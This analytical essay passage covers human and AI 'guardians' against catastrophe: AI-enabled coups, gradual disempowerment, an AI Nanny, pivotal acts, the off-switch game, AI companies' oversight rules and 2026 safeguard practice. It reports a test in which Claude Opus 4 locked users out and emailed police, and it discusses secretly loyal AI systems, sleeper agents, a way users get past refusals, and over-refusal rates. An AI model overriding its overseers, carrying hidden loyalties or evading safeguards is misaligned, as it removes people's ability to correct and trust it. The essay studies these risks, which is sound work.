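Soon after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had been only about half sure. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, not rocket engines.

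Petrov's case shows that a person free to use his judgment can catch a machine's error. He relied on an idea of how a war would start, which the software did not have. A rule requiring him to report every alarm as genuine would have left the decision to people with even less time to think.

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a missile warning to be false, but this does not show that he alone prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch missiles, and the commanders above him might have waited for radar confirmation or doubted the warning themselves. It is also a single case, and the same distrust of the machine would have been a mistake if the missiles had been real. Testing whether officers' discretion makes a warning system safer would require comparing how often they reject false alarms with how often they would reject true ones, and there is no record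 of true ones.

Van Buuren mentions disobedience, technical failure and the weather among the things that have prevented nuclear accidents. If people sometimes prevent disasters by breaking procedure, a guardian that makes its staff more obedient could lose an unwritten safeguard.

### The evidence that is missing

Historians can document guardians' failures much more easily than their successes, which makes guardians look worse than they are. The Great Leap famine killed tens of millions of people, while a pandemic that someone quietly prevented would leave no deaths to count. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because it also hides failures. Outsiders had no proof of the Soviet program until the 1990s and could not see many of the Polynesian records until 2013, so some failures are probably still hidden. The oversight board's report on telephone records is unusually useful because the board's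 members could look for secret successes, and they found hardly any.

Even complete records would show little about whether a guardian prevents rare catastrophes. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent without a guardian and half a percent with one. The chance of a catastrophe-free century is then about 37 percent without the guardian and 61 percent with it. Such a century is only about 1.7 times as likely if the guardian halves the risk as it is if the guardian has no effect, so it is weak evidence that the guardian works.

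Past guardians also operated while other governments existed. Alibek could leave for the United States, and foreign scientists could help investigate the deaths in Sverdlovsk. People under a worldwide guardian would have no outside help.

Smallpox was also a single, familiar disease with visible symptoms, no animal host and an effective vaccine, so health workers knew what to look for and how to respond. A guardian against an unknown black ball would start without that knowledge.

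## AI as the guardian's enforcer and as the guardian

Every guardian in history has depended on people. A vaccinator could decline to break down a door, Alibek could leave the Soviet weapons program and describe it to the Americans, and Petrov could decide that his instruments were wrong. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change this in two ways. Rulers could use AI systems to carry out orders that people would refuse, or people could put an AI system in charge, hoping that it would judge better than any ruler.

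### Rulers who need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the first possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. They point out that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. They ask what would happen if AI systems surpassed the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

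The most direct danger is an AI workforce that obeys one person. An army of autonomous drones and robots could follow a president's unlawful orders, and strikes would lose their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. Each person a ruler replaces with a machine also leaves one fewer who might refuse. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through twenty officers, each with a 90 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If obedient machines replace all but three of them, it rises to about 73 percent. These figures are only an illustration, because real officers watch one another and often change sides together.

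AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could order the systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. Armies and ministries might eventually buy systems that all answered to that person. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. A few people could also keep the most capable systems for themselves. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening, so someone with sole access to the best hacking tools might need to control only part of a country's robots.

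The report ends its summary with a story set in 2030. Nathan Reeves, the head of a centralized US AI project, fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, so he makes every new system secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and promises "a more rational governance structure". Reeves acts as a guardian, though nobody appointed him, because he seizes power partly to prevent a catastrophe.

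Much weaker technology can already help a government escape control. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares systems that enable authoritarianism under different kinds of government. The features they share include centralized data, gaps in oversight, and officials who rely too heavily on automation. These features do not correspond closely to the type of regime, and the systems need not be advanced or even very accurate. An inaccurate system may frighten people nearly as well as an accurate one, so a ruler could intimidate dissidents with software far worse than the video-sorting software that Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would need to catch bomb-makers.

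### Doubts about AI-enabled coups

Military automation has fallen short of its supporters' hopes before. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that the complexity and uncertainty of conflict tend to frustrate ambitious uses of automation, and that AI works best where stable institutions supply orderly data and clear tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that robots could soon conquer a foreign country. The argument is less reassuring about a coup, because a capital city with maps, cameras and identity records is the kind of orderly environment that suits AI.

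A powerful AI system might also endanger the ruler who owns it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because the systems may break the law or undermine the regime, and because automation will leave many citizens unemployed and angry. The first danger could deter a cautious dictator. But if an AI system overthrew its ruler, the public would not necessarily regain power, and unemployed citizens threaten a ruler less if he no longer needs soldiers to suppress them.

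*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power does not by itself amount to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts either has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. Davidson and his coauthors argue that AI removes the people who would have corrected it. But they do not show how likely the steps toward this are, and several have not happened yet. For example, no army has replaced most of its soldiers.

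They recommend that AI companies train their systems to refuse to help with coups, have outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable ones with several independent groups. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and let nobody command enough of it to stage a coup. They admit that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these protections, but they think that some would be hard to remove, and that leaders may never consider a coup if they see no opening for one. A reader commenting on the report warns that leaders who fear an AI-enabled coup may respond by installing their own allies in the AI companies, which would make a coup by their side easier.

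If machines could refuse unlawful orders, they could restore some of the check that soldiers provide. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war and asks whether military AI can allow the kind of disobedience that people have shown. It suggests that each country should insist that its *adversaries* keep people in charge of their weapons. A country can distrust the enemy's officers and still prefer them to a machine that pursues a military objective without compassion. Training machines to disobey would be riskier than keeping people in charge, because somebody has to decide which orders the machines should reject, and that person could exempt their own orders.

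### Losing authority without a seizure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their authority even if nobody tried to take it. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. Culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in these roles, organizations that use it will outcompete those that don't, and companies, governments and culture will become less responsive to what people want.

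A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would depend little on its citizens' work, so it would have less incentive to represent them. It could also use AI to influence what they believe, which would make organized resistance harder. People's loss of influence in one area could then weaken their influence in others. For example, companies with few human employees could use their wealth to obtain laws that favor further automation. "Gradual Disempowerment" maintains that making each AI system do what its designer intends would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

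*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes a small-scale version of the process. A system that can only give advice gains control over events as its user stops questioning it, and its own answers influence how quickly that happens. A company may check before launch that no single answer could do much harm, but the amount of harm an answer can do will change once people start using the system. An official might still have the legal power to reject an AI adviser's plans years after losing the habit of reading them.

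The podcast host Rob Wiblin put an obvious objection to David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*: if people own all the AI systems, they will receive the profits, so it is hard to see how they become poorer. Duvenaud answered that competition creates a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI is perfectly loyal. The owners of one company might tell their AI to make it as strong as possible, while a rival's owners give the same instruction but add that people must stay in charge. If this condition weakens the rival at all, and only the stronger company survives, it will be the one that did not insist on human control.

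Much depends on whether only one company can survive. If the condition made the second company fall behind by 2 percent a year, it would be about 36 percent of its rival's size after fifty years. It would lose much of its influence but still exist. Critics also doubt that the first company's owners would give up control so carelessly. Shareholders, directors and politicians all want to keep their power, and a loyal AI could warn them if a reorganization would take it away. This argument is fairly convincing about the owners, but it is less reassuring for people who own little and live on their wages, because they would depend on the state to tax AI and share the proceeds just as the state came to need them less.

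*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that considers giving AI agents a corporate form, replies to the fear of gradual disempowerment that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Supporters of the disempowerment thesis point out that formal power can become hollow, and mention the British monarch, in whose name the government still acts. The example is awkward for them because English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's forces fought Charles I and then executed him, and James II fled an invasion. Still, voting restrains a government only while the government cannot restrain the voters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that rulers can restrain voters by limiting free speech, for example, and that unequal access to AI may help them.

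Davidson is skeptical of the gradual scenario. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he guesses that it is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend). He also asks whether people could deal with the problems as they emerge, and objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so an AI that shared their goals might give them more effective control over their circumstances, and refusing its help could be a grave mistake. Accepting that help is delegation as long as people can take the decisions back. Once they can't, the surrender argument against guardians applies, whether they lost the ability in a coup or let it lapse.

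### An AI nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed considering an AI guardian in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). The "singularity" is a point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict or control the outcome. Goertzel feared that somebody would build such a machine before anyone understood how to do it safely, or would misuse some other advanced technology.

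Goertzel's *AI Nanny* would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control over many robots. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its mission, and would help abolish disease and scarcity. Goertzel wanted its designers to build in strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel was not sure that building it was a good idea, but he thought the alternatives were dangerous enough to justify studying it.

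Bostrom's global policing would suffer from tired, corrupt or ambitious officers, and a machine might avoid all three faults. An AI Nanny with fixed goals would also need no successor for most of its term, which answers part of Caplan's argument about how regimes fall. But if those goals were mistaken, no successor would come in during that time to correct them. The engineers would need to specify what counts as a threat, what people would oppose, and when a goal has been misunderstood, and be sure that a machine more intelligent than they are would follow these specifications. Engineers who could do that might have little need for the delay, since these are largely the problems the AI Nanny was meant to give people time to solve.

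Even a small annual risk would also add up over the AI Nanny's two-century term. If it had a 0.1 percent chance each year of falling under a faction's control or turning out to have the wrong goals, the chance of this happening before the term ended would be about 18 percent. The sunset clause is also odd, because it transfers power to another guardian instead of returning it to the public.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways powerful AI systems could disempower people. *Domination* is illegitimate power over people's actions. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter and friends. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over how civilization develops. An AI Nanny that worked as planned would protect people from incapacitation and might make most of them healthier and richer,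 but it would still largely disenfranchise them. Whether it would dominate them depends on what makes power legitimate. A basketball coach has power over the players without dominating them, because they consented and the coach serves their interests, but the players can also leave the team.

Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems acquire a great deal of power, and concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely strong systems, which remain speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. But an AI Nanny would not need to seek power, because its builders would give it that power.

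People under an AI guardian would have little to bargain with if it turned out badly. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues formally that an AI system that does not care about humans has a reason to leave them what they need only while what it gains from them, plus what it would lose in a conflict, is worth more to it than the land, food and energy they use. As the system learns to do without people, its gains from trading with them fall to zero. Economic growth does not change this, because it gives an indifferent AI no reason to share. People would keep some leverage by controlling chips and data centers, but an AI Nanny with authority over dangerous technology would probably control those as well. The argument does not apply to an AI that cares about people, so the outcome depends on whether the guardian's builders succeeded in making it care.

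### Acting once and then stepping back

A *pivotal act* would use AI power more briefly. The term, which comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, now usually means a single drastic step that stops anyone from building an uncontrollable AI. His best-known example is an AI system that destroys the specialized chips needed to train others. He offered it to illustrate the scale of action required, not as a plan. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains why this use of power might not stay brief. A group with an overwhelming lead in AI could forcibly stop every rival program, which would permanently establish its dominance over them.

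Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies dangers from advanced AI, defends pivotal acts against the charge that a few people should not decide everyone's future. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he agrees that they should not. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since none exists, he thinks whoever is able to prevent a catastrophe should do it. He thinks they should end the immediate danger and then leave the larger questions to some process that lets morality develop. He compares settling those questions themselves to the Romans fixing their moral views for all time. This would be *lock-in*, a state that nobody can later change from inside or outside.

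Soares therefore wants a brief override with one narrow purpose, much like the early Roman dictatorship, but he has no equivalent of the Senate. He trusts the people involved because he thinks solving the technical problem would take unusual competence, and that the researchers he knows sincerely want to avoid imposing their own values on the future. Dahl's objection about selecting guardians applies here with some force. Technical skill is weak evidence of moral judgment, the first person to get the machine may not be one of the researchers Soares knows, and nobody outside the group could make them hand over power. Soares himself thinks that probably nobody will get that far, because researchers do not yet know how to make a very powerful AI pursue a chosen goal.

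Merely intending a pivotal act could do harm, as the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in a 2022 essay. A company that plans to shut down all its competitors gives them and their governments a reason to treat it as a threat and to speed up their own AI work. Critch would rather have many institutions share the work of making AI safe. A defender of pivotal acts can reply that these institutions may be too slow, as Bostrom says of building surveillance only after a dangerous discovery. But the unilateralist's curse applies to pivotal acts too, since the group that acted first would probably be the one that most overrated its own AI.

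### Whether a human or an AI would be the worse ruler

People may have to decide whether to work harder to prevent a takeover by a person or by an AI. Davidson has argued that a takeover by one person might be even worse. Someone who plots to rule the world is unlikely to be a typical person, and power might bring out the worst in him. An AI trained to be honest and considerate might keep some of those qualities even if it took over. But an AI that seized power would have shown that its training failed in an important way. Its goals might have no place for people at all, whereas even a cruel dictator usually wants some people alive.

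In an exchange below *AI-Enabled Coups*, a reader supposes that a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and would prevent one by ending the competition to build AI quickly. If an AI takeover does 100 units of harm, a human one does 10. If the chance of an AI takeover is 20 percent, leaving things alone has an expected harm of 20, so a coup would be the better outcome. On this reasoning, a coup is better whenever the chance of an AI takeover is above 10 percent, a threshold that depends on how bad the two takeovers are relative to each other.

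The reply is that the two risks are not independent. A plotter who relies on AI to seize power cannot easily have people supervise it, because most people oppose him. If the AI still hands the power back to him, it was probably under control already, and the danger he claims to have prevented was small. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover in those circumstances would have been only 3 percent. The coup then causes a loss of 10 units to avoid an expected loss of 3. The reader answered that a misaligned AI might keep a human leader in place for a while because he was useful, in which case the coup would have prevented nothing and people might not know which kind of takeover they had suffered.

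This reply seems right, but it only weakens the case for preferring a human takeover and doesn't show that the original one-to-ten ratio was wrong. Some measures, such as checking AI systems for hidden loyalties, protect against both kinds of takeover, since a system that secretly serves a human and one that serves its own aims would both have something to hide. Other measures involve a trade-off. A single government project might keep AI out of careless hands, but it would also give a would-be dictator just one institution to capture.

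### When an AI should defer to people

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, uses decision theory to give a more precise account of when an AI system should let people stop it. In the paper, a robot is considering an action but does not know how valuable it would be to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it.

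Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 or −12 with equal chance, and switching off is worth 0. Acting without waiting for a person yields −1 on average. If the robot waits for someone who always judges correctly, that person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting yields 5 on average. This is the option value of leaving a decision open, except that the new information comes from a person instead of a survey.

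If, however, the person errs with probability *e* in either direction, waiting yields 5 − 11*e*. Waiting is still better than switching off if *e* is below about 45 percent, so a very uncertain robot should accept quite poor supervision. But if the robot is 90 percent sure that the action is good, acting yields 7.8 and waiting yields 9 − 10.2*e*, so by its own estimate the robot should ignore the person once *e* is above about 12 percent.

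| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting alone | Deferring, person never errs | Deferring, person errs 10% of the time | Deferring, person errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 5 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 7.8 | 9 | 7.98 | 6.96 |

An overconfident robot will therefore override people wrongly. Suppose it is 90 percent sure that its action is good, the true chance is 50 percent, and the person errs 20 percent of the time. The robot will act alone because it expects 7.8 from acting and 6.96 from waiting for the person's decision. It will actually get −1 on average, while waiting would have given it 2.8. It can't find the error by checking its calculation, because the error is in the confidence it started with.

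The stakes matter as well. Let *p* be the robot's confidence, *G* the gain if the action is good and *L* the loss if it is bad. Acting alone looks better than deferring when

*e* / (1 − *e*) > (1 − *p*)*L* / (*pG*).

When the action would prevent a catastrophe, the gain, *G*, is enormous. If *G* is 1,000 instead of 10 and the robot is still 90 percent sure, it will override anyone who errs more than about 0.13 percent of the time, which is practically everyone. An AI guardian that reasoned this way would defer on small matters and act alone on the largest, where a mistaken override would do the most damage. If its designers account for that damage by raising *L* to 1,000, the threshold rises to 10 percent. With equal stakes, the robot should act alone only if it is less likely to be wrong than the person is.

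The game also assumes that the person really decides. If they approve every proposal, waiting is worth the same as acting alone, which is −1 in the first example. A user will start approving everything if the adviser wears down their habit of questioning its proposals.

Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that tries to work out what they want and acts on that can do better than one that carries out every order literally. The advantage shrinks or disappears if the robot's model of the person is wrong, for example because it leaves out something the person cares about. A guardian that understood health and safety but had no notion of privacy would misread every objection to its cameras as a mistake. The paper suggests that robots should sometimes decline orders but lean toward obedience,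 and look for signs that their model is wrong.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two of the largest AI companies have published rules on how far their systems may act against human decisions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, tells Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development, even above its broader ethical judgment. Claude may disagree, raise concerns and refuse to take part as a conscientious objector, but it may not use deception or sabotage. For now, it should also practically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization.

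The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions. One forbids Claude from ever helping anyone make biological weapons capable of mass casualties, and another forbids it from helping any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. These rules restrict what Claude does but do not direct it to stop others. Anthropic's reason for the second prohibition is the same one Davidson and his coauthors give, that such seizures used to require many people's cooperation. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to cooperate, as those people could.

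The December 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec takes a similar position. The model should not adopt goals beyond those that follow from its instructions and the Spec, which rules out enforcing law or morality on its own initiative. If someone seems to be in imminent danger, it should offer safety advice even if nobody has asked, but it should not take a drastic step such as calling the police without the user's confirmation. In the table of degrees, both companies allow their models to warn people and to refuse to help, but not to go much further.

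The off-switch game formalizes the kind of reasons both companies give. Anthropic accepts that its training is imperfect and that a model could have bad values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it, so people need to be able to correct it. A model often sees only part of a situation, and someone may be deceiving it to provoke an intervention. Many copies of a model also make the same mistake at once. If a model had 100 million conversations a day and wrongly detected a disaster in one of every million, it would intervene wrongly 100 times a day.

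In May 2025 Anthropic reported on test scenarios that gave its model Claude Opus 4 command-line access, instructions to take initiative, and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. The model sometimes locked users out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police. The scenarios were artificial, but a model cannot always tell real fraud from planted documents.

One objection is that an AI system bound by these rules may stand by during a disaster. Suppose a model that keeps a chemical plant's records learns that a manager has disabled a safety valve. It can warn the manager and refuse to falsify the log. If the manager ignores the warning, the model is not allowed to alert the regulator on its own, and people could die. Anthropic acknowledges that a model that never goes rogue won't do so even when it would be right. Anthropic accepts this because nobody can yet verify an AI's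 motives well enough to distinguish those cases from the ones where going rogue would be wrong.

That seems reasonable as a temporary policy, but it leaves an unnecessary gap. The plant's owner could authorize the model in advance to contact a safety officer, or a legislature could create an office to receive such reports and check them before anyone acted. The model would then supply evidence to a human institution without overriding anybody. Anthropic cites the lack of such arrangements as one reason for its caution, so governments could reduce the problem without waiting for better AI.

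Experiments suggest that no single character for an AI removes the difficulty. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained language models on three sets of principles. One described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, with dignity, autonomy and projects of its own. Another described an agent that is subordinate by nature and takes its goals from people. The third was a general list of helpful and harmless behavior. For each set, a model criticized and rewrote answers to fit the principles, and the researchers then trained the language models on the rewritten answers. They began with a small model, Mistral-7B, and repeated the main tests on two larger ones.

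The virtuous models did especially well at refusing to help with weapons, harassment and other crimes. But with more training, they more often endorsed and displayed attitudes that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, such as wanting more capabilities or less human monitoring. The subordinate models showed these attitudes least but were the easiest for a malicious user to misuse. The researchers did not measure paternalism, such as whether a model would override people for their own good, and some of what they counted as risky is mild, such as wanting a justification before being shut down. The results still matter for a guardian, because an AI that resists a tyrant's orders may also resist its legitimate supervisors, while one that always obeys its supervisors will also obey anyone who seizes their position.

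Del Pinal and colleagues note that Anthropic's constitution also aims to make Claude a wise and virtuous agent. Anthropic tries to avoid the trade-off by adding a separate priority on human oversight. The researchers did not test that combination, and it is an open question whether the priority would hold in a much more capable system that was convinced it was right.

Even if rules prevent an AI from overriding people, its maker can still use it to override them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that if a model's built-in norms coerce its users, the person or organization that chose those norms is coercing them, with the AI only as the means. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that a system designed to help people flourish can become paternalistic if it hides its values and steers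 everyone toward the same few. They want many legitimate centers of oversight and models that communities can adapt.

Whether such norms coerce anyone depends partly on the alternatives. A user who dislikes one company's restrictions can switch to another company, so those restrictions may be only a nuisance. Businesses already had few alternatives in 2025. According to figures cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88 percent of the language-model services that companies built into their own software that year. If all three adopted the same rule, most of those companies would have to accept it, even though no legislature had voted for it.

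## How AI companies and governments override choices now

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both blocked ordinary customers from using the most dangerous capabilities of models they sold. Each company wrote its own rules for these restrictions, as DNA suppliers did when screening was voluntary. Governments also overrode the companies, most openly when the Pentagon barred Anthropic from its contracts after a dispute over two limits on military use.

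### Deciding who gets a dangerous skill

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity, a level it had never given a model before. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a goal.

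OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws. On that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

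OpenAI decided to release Astra anyway, with limits on advanced cybersecurity work. Only a small group of testers would start with the full capabilities, and other defenders would get them later through a program called Daybreak Blue. The testers include the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the organizations. OpenAI already had a vetting scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it was expanding in April to thousands of verified people and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Under OpenAI's terms for the scheme, even these users may not steal data, create malware or test systems without authorization.

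Anthropic does something similar by selling one model under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The company also applies extra biological safeguards to Claude Opus 5.5, which it released later in September.

This is licensing in the table of degrees. A public licensing office would normally publish its criteria and answer to a legislature, whereas OpenAI rates the danger, chooses the licensees and sells to them. Fortune reports that OpenAI considers defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue. In return, the public gets a faster response. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and strengthened its protections over several weeks, and few legislatures could have written a licensing law in that time.

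### What a refused user can do

Software makes most of the individual decisions. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes a two-stage system in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which decides whether to block it. OpenAI refuses more kinds of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Its announcement gives no criteria for that judgment, so a customer labeled higher risk would have trouble showing that the label was wrong.

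When Fable's safeguards block a request, the system switches to a less capable Opus model and tells the user. Anthropic says Opus can answer most legitimate requests. Users can switch back to Fable, but the safeguards may block them again while the original question is still in the conversation, so editing it first often helps. This gets a user past a refusal without anyone considering whether the refusal was right. NeuralTrust mentions a Cyber Verification Program through which Anthropic can lift blocks on security professionals' work, such as bug bounty research.

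OpenAI's monitoring can also pause Astra in the middle of a task. People using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may get to review the paused action and continue, but for a business that connects to the model directly, the task stops. *Path to Astra* warns that the monitoring will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but describes no way to appeal.

Users initially could not appeal against one of Anthropic's safeguards because they could not see it. When the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited how much the model would help people develop advanced language models. The biology and cybersecurity safeguards notified users, but this one made answers worse without telling them, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*. Open-source researchers and AI safety experts both objected. Anthropic apologized, told Fortune (2026) that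 it had made "the wrong tradeoff," and promised to make the safeguard visible.

Quietly weakening an answer harms the user more than openly refusing, though it may look milder. A user who is refused can go to another company, but one who unknowingly gets a bad answer may spend weeks building on it. A rule enforced this way would also fail the legal test that people should be able to know what restricts them. The secrecy was particularly awkward in this case because some of the people developing language models are Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic could tell users that it had intervened and still keep the filter's details secret, since a detailed explanation could help an attacker, as with DNA orders.

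### The size of the false alarms

In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The agency was using the general commercial model, whose safeguards were not adapted to its work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and that nothing suggested the CDC was unhappy with the result. The CDC has a better reason than most customers to ask about dangerous germs, and it can also get the company's attention more easily.

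Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's own testing. Many of the earlier fallbacks had interrupted everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. If the old safeguards stopped 1,000 conversations, the new ones would stop about 150. Anthropic evidently considered nearly all of the other 850 safe to answer, so most of the people the old filter interrupted were probably harmless. The figure does not show how many of the remaining 150 are also harmless, or whether the looser filter lets through something dangerous.

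False positives can also increase. When Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 with a new classifier, it said the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. OpenAI likewise expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wanted, even in work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the miss rate fell from 41 to 8.5 percent. At the lower rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters and account monitoring that may catch someone who keeps trying. But a miss rate on test attacks and a percentage fall in fallbacks are not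 enough to calculate what share of refused users were dangerous, as was possible in the DNA example.

### How much harm the refusals prevent

Refusing a request prevents harm only if the person could have done more damage with the answer than without it. In a randomized trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with biology lab work. They asked 153 novices to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with about five (6.6 percent) in the other group.

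This is only weak evidence that AI models did little for complete beginners, and so that refusing to help beginners prevented little harm, because so few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though the differences could have been due to chance. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. The result is also poor evidence about trained biologists who are stuck on one difficult step, and who are probably more dangerous than beginners.

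Companies have stronger evidence for restricting cyber capabilities than biological ones, because a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself does not need a skilled user, while biological work still requires someone to handle cells and equipment. But the worst biological case is more severe, since an engineered pandemic might meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation, while most damage from a cyberattack can be repaired.

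A refusal also works only until the user can get the same help elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail closed ones by about four months. Users can remove an open model's refusals, and no company can cut off a copy running on a user's own computer. A closed model's refusal may therefore delay a user by only about four months, although the gap could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill.

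If companies with early access to Astra fixed half of the remaining serious flaws in their software every two months, a quarter of the flaws would remain when an equally capable open model arrived after four months. This is a good argument for giving defenders access first, as OpenAI does. It is weaker for biology, where a vaccine could take longer than four months to develop and distribute. To delay the danger for longer, a government would have to restrict open models too.

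### Reporting a user to the police

A company that sees signs of a planned attack can close the user's account or tell the police. On February 10, 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then six people at the local secondary school. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier for discussions of gun violence. According to lawsuits described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), an internal safety team recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled it and deactivated the account, and the shooter then opened another.

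OpenAI's leaders reportedly judged that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat, and the company cited the user's privacy. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public but did not require it to. Chief executive Sam Altman later apologized for not alerting the police. The company disputes part of the lawsuits' account of who made the decision. A spokesperson said in Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI* that the company has since changed how it assesses and escalates threats and how it detects banned users who return.

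British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, after dozens of suits by families and survivors. The province claims in its complaint that a single call to the police could have prevented the shooting, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. That may be true, but no court has tested it. The police might have found no grounds to detain someone over a conversation, and outsiders cannot judge how alarming the conversation was. Attorney General Niki Sharma said that OpenAI had refused to show it to provincial officials.

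A lower threshold would have drawbacks too. Suppose that reviewers flag 1,000 accounts a year for planning violence, and ten of those users would go on to attack somebody. A rule that requires an imminent threat might produce 20 reports and catch two of the ten. Reporting everyone would catch the other eight, but would also send the police to about 970 more harmless people, or roughly 120 for each additional attacker. Many people would accept that if the police only made a short visit. They might feel differently if armed officers came to the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or if troubled people stopped talking about their thoughts.

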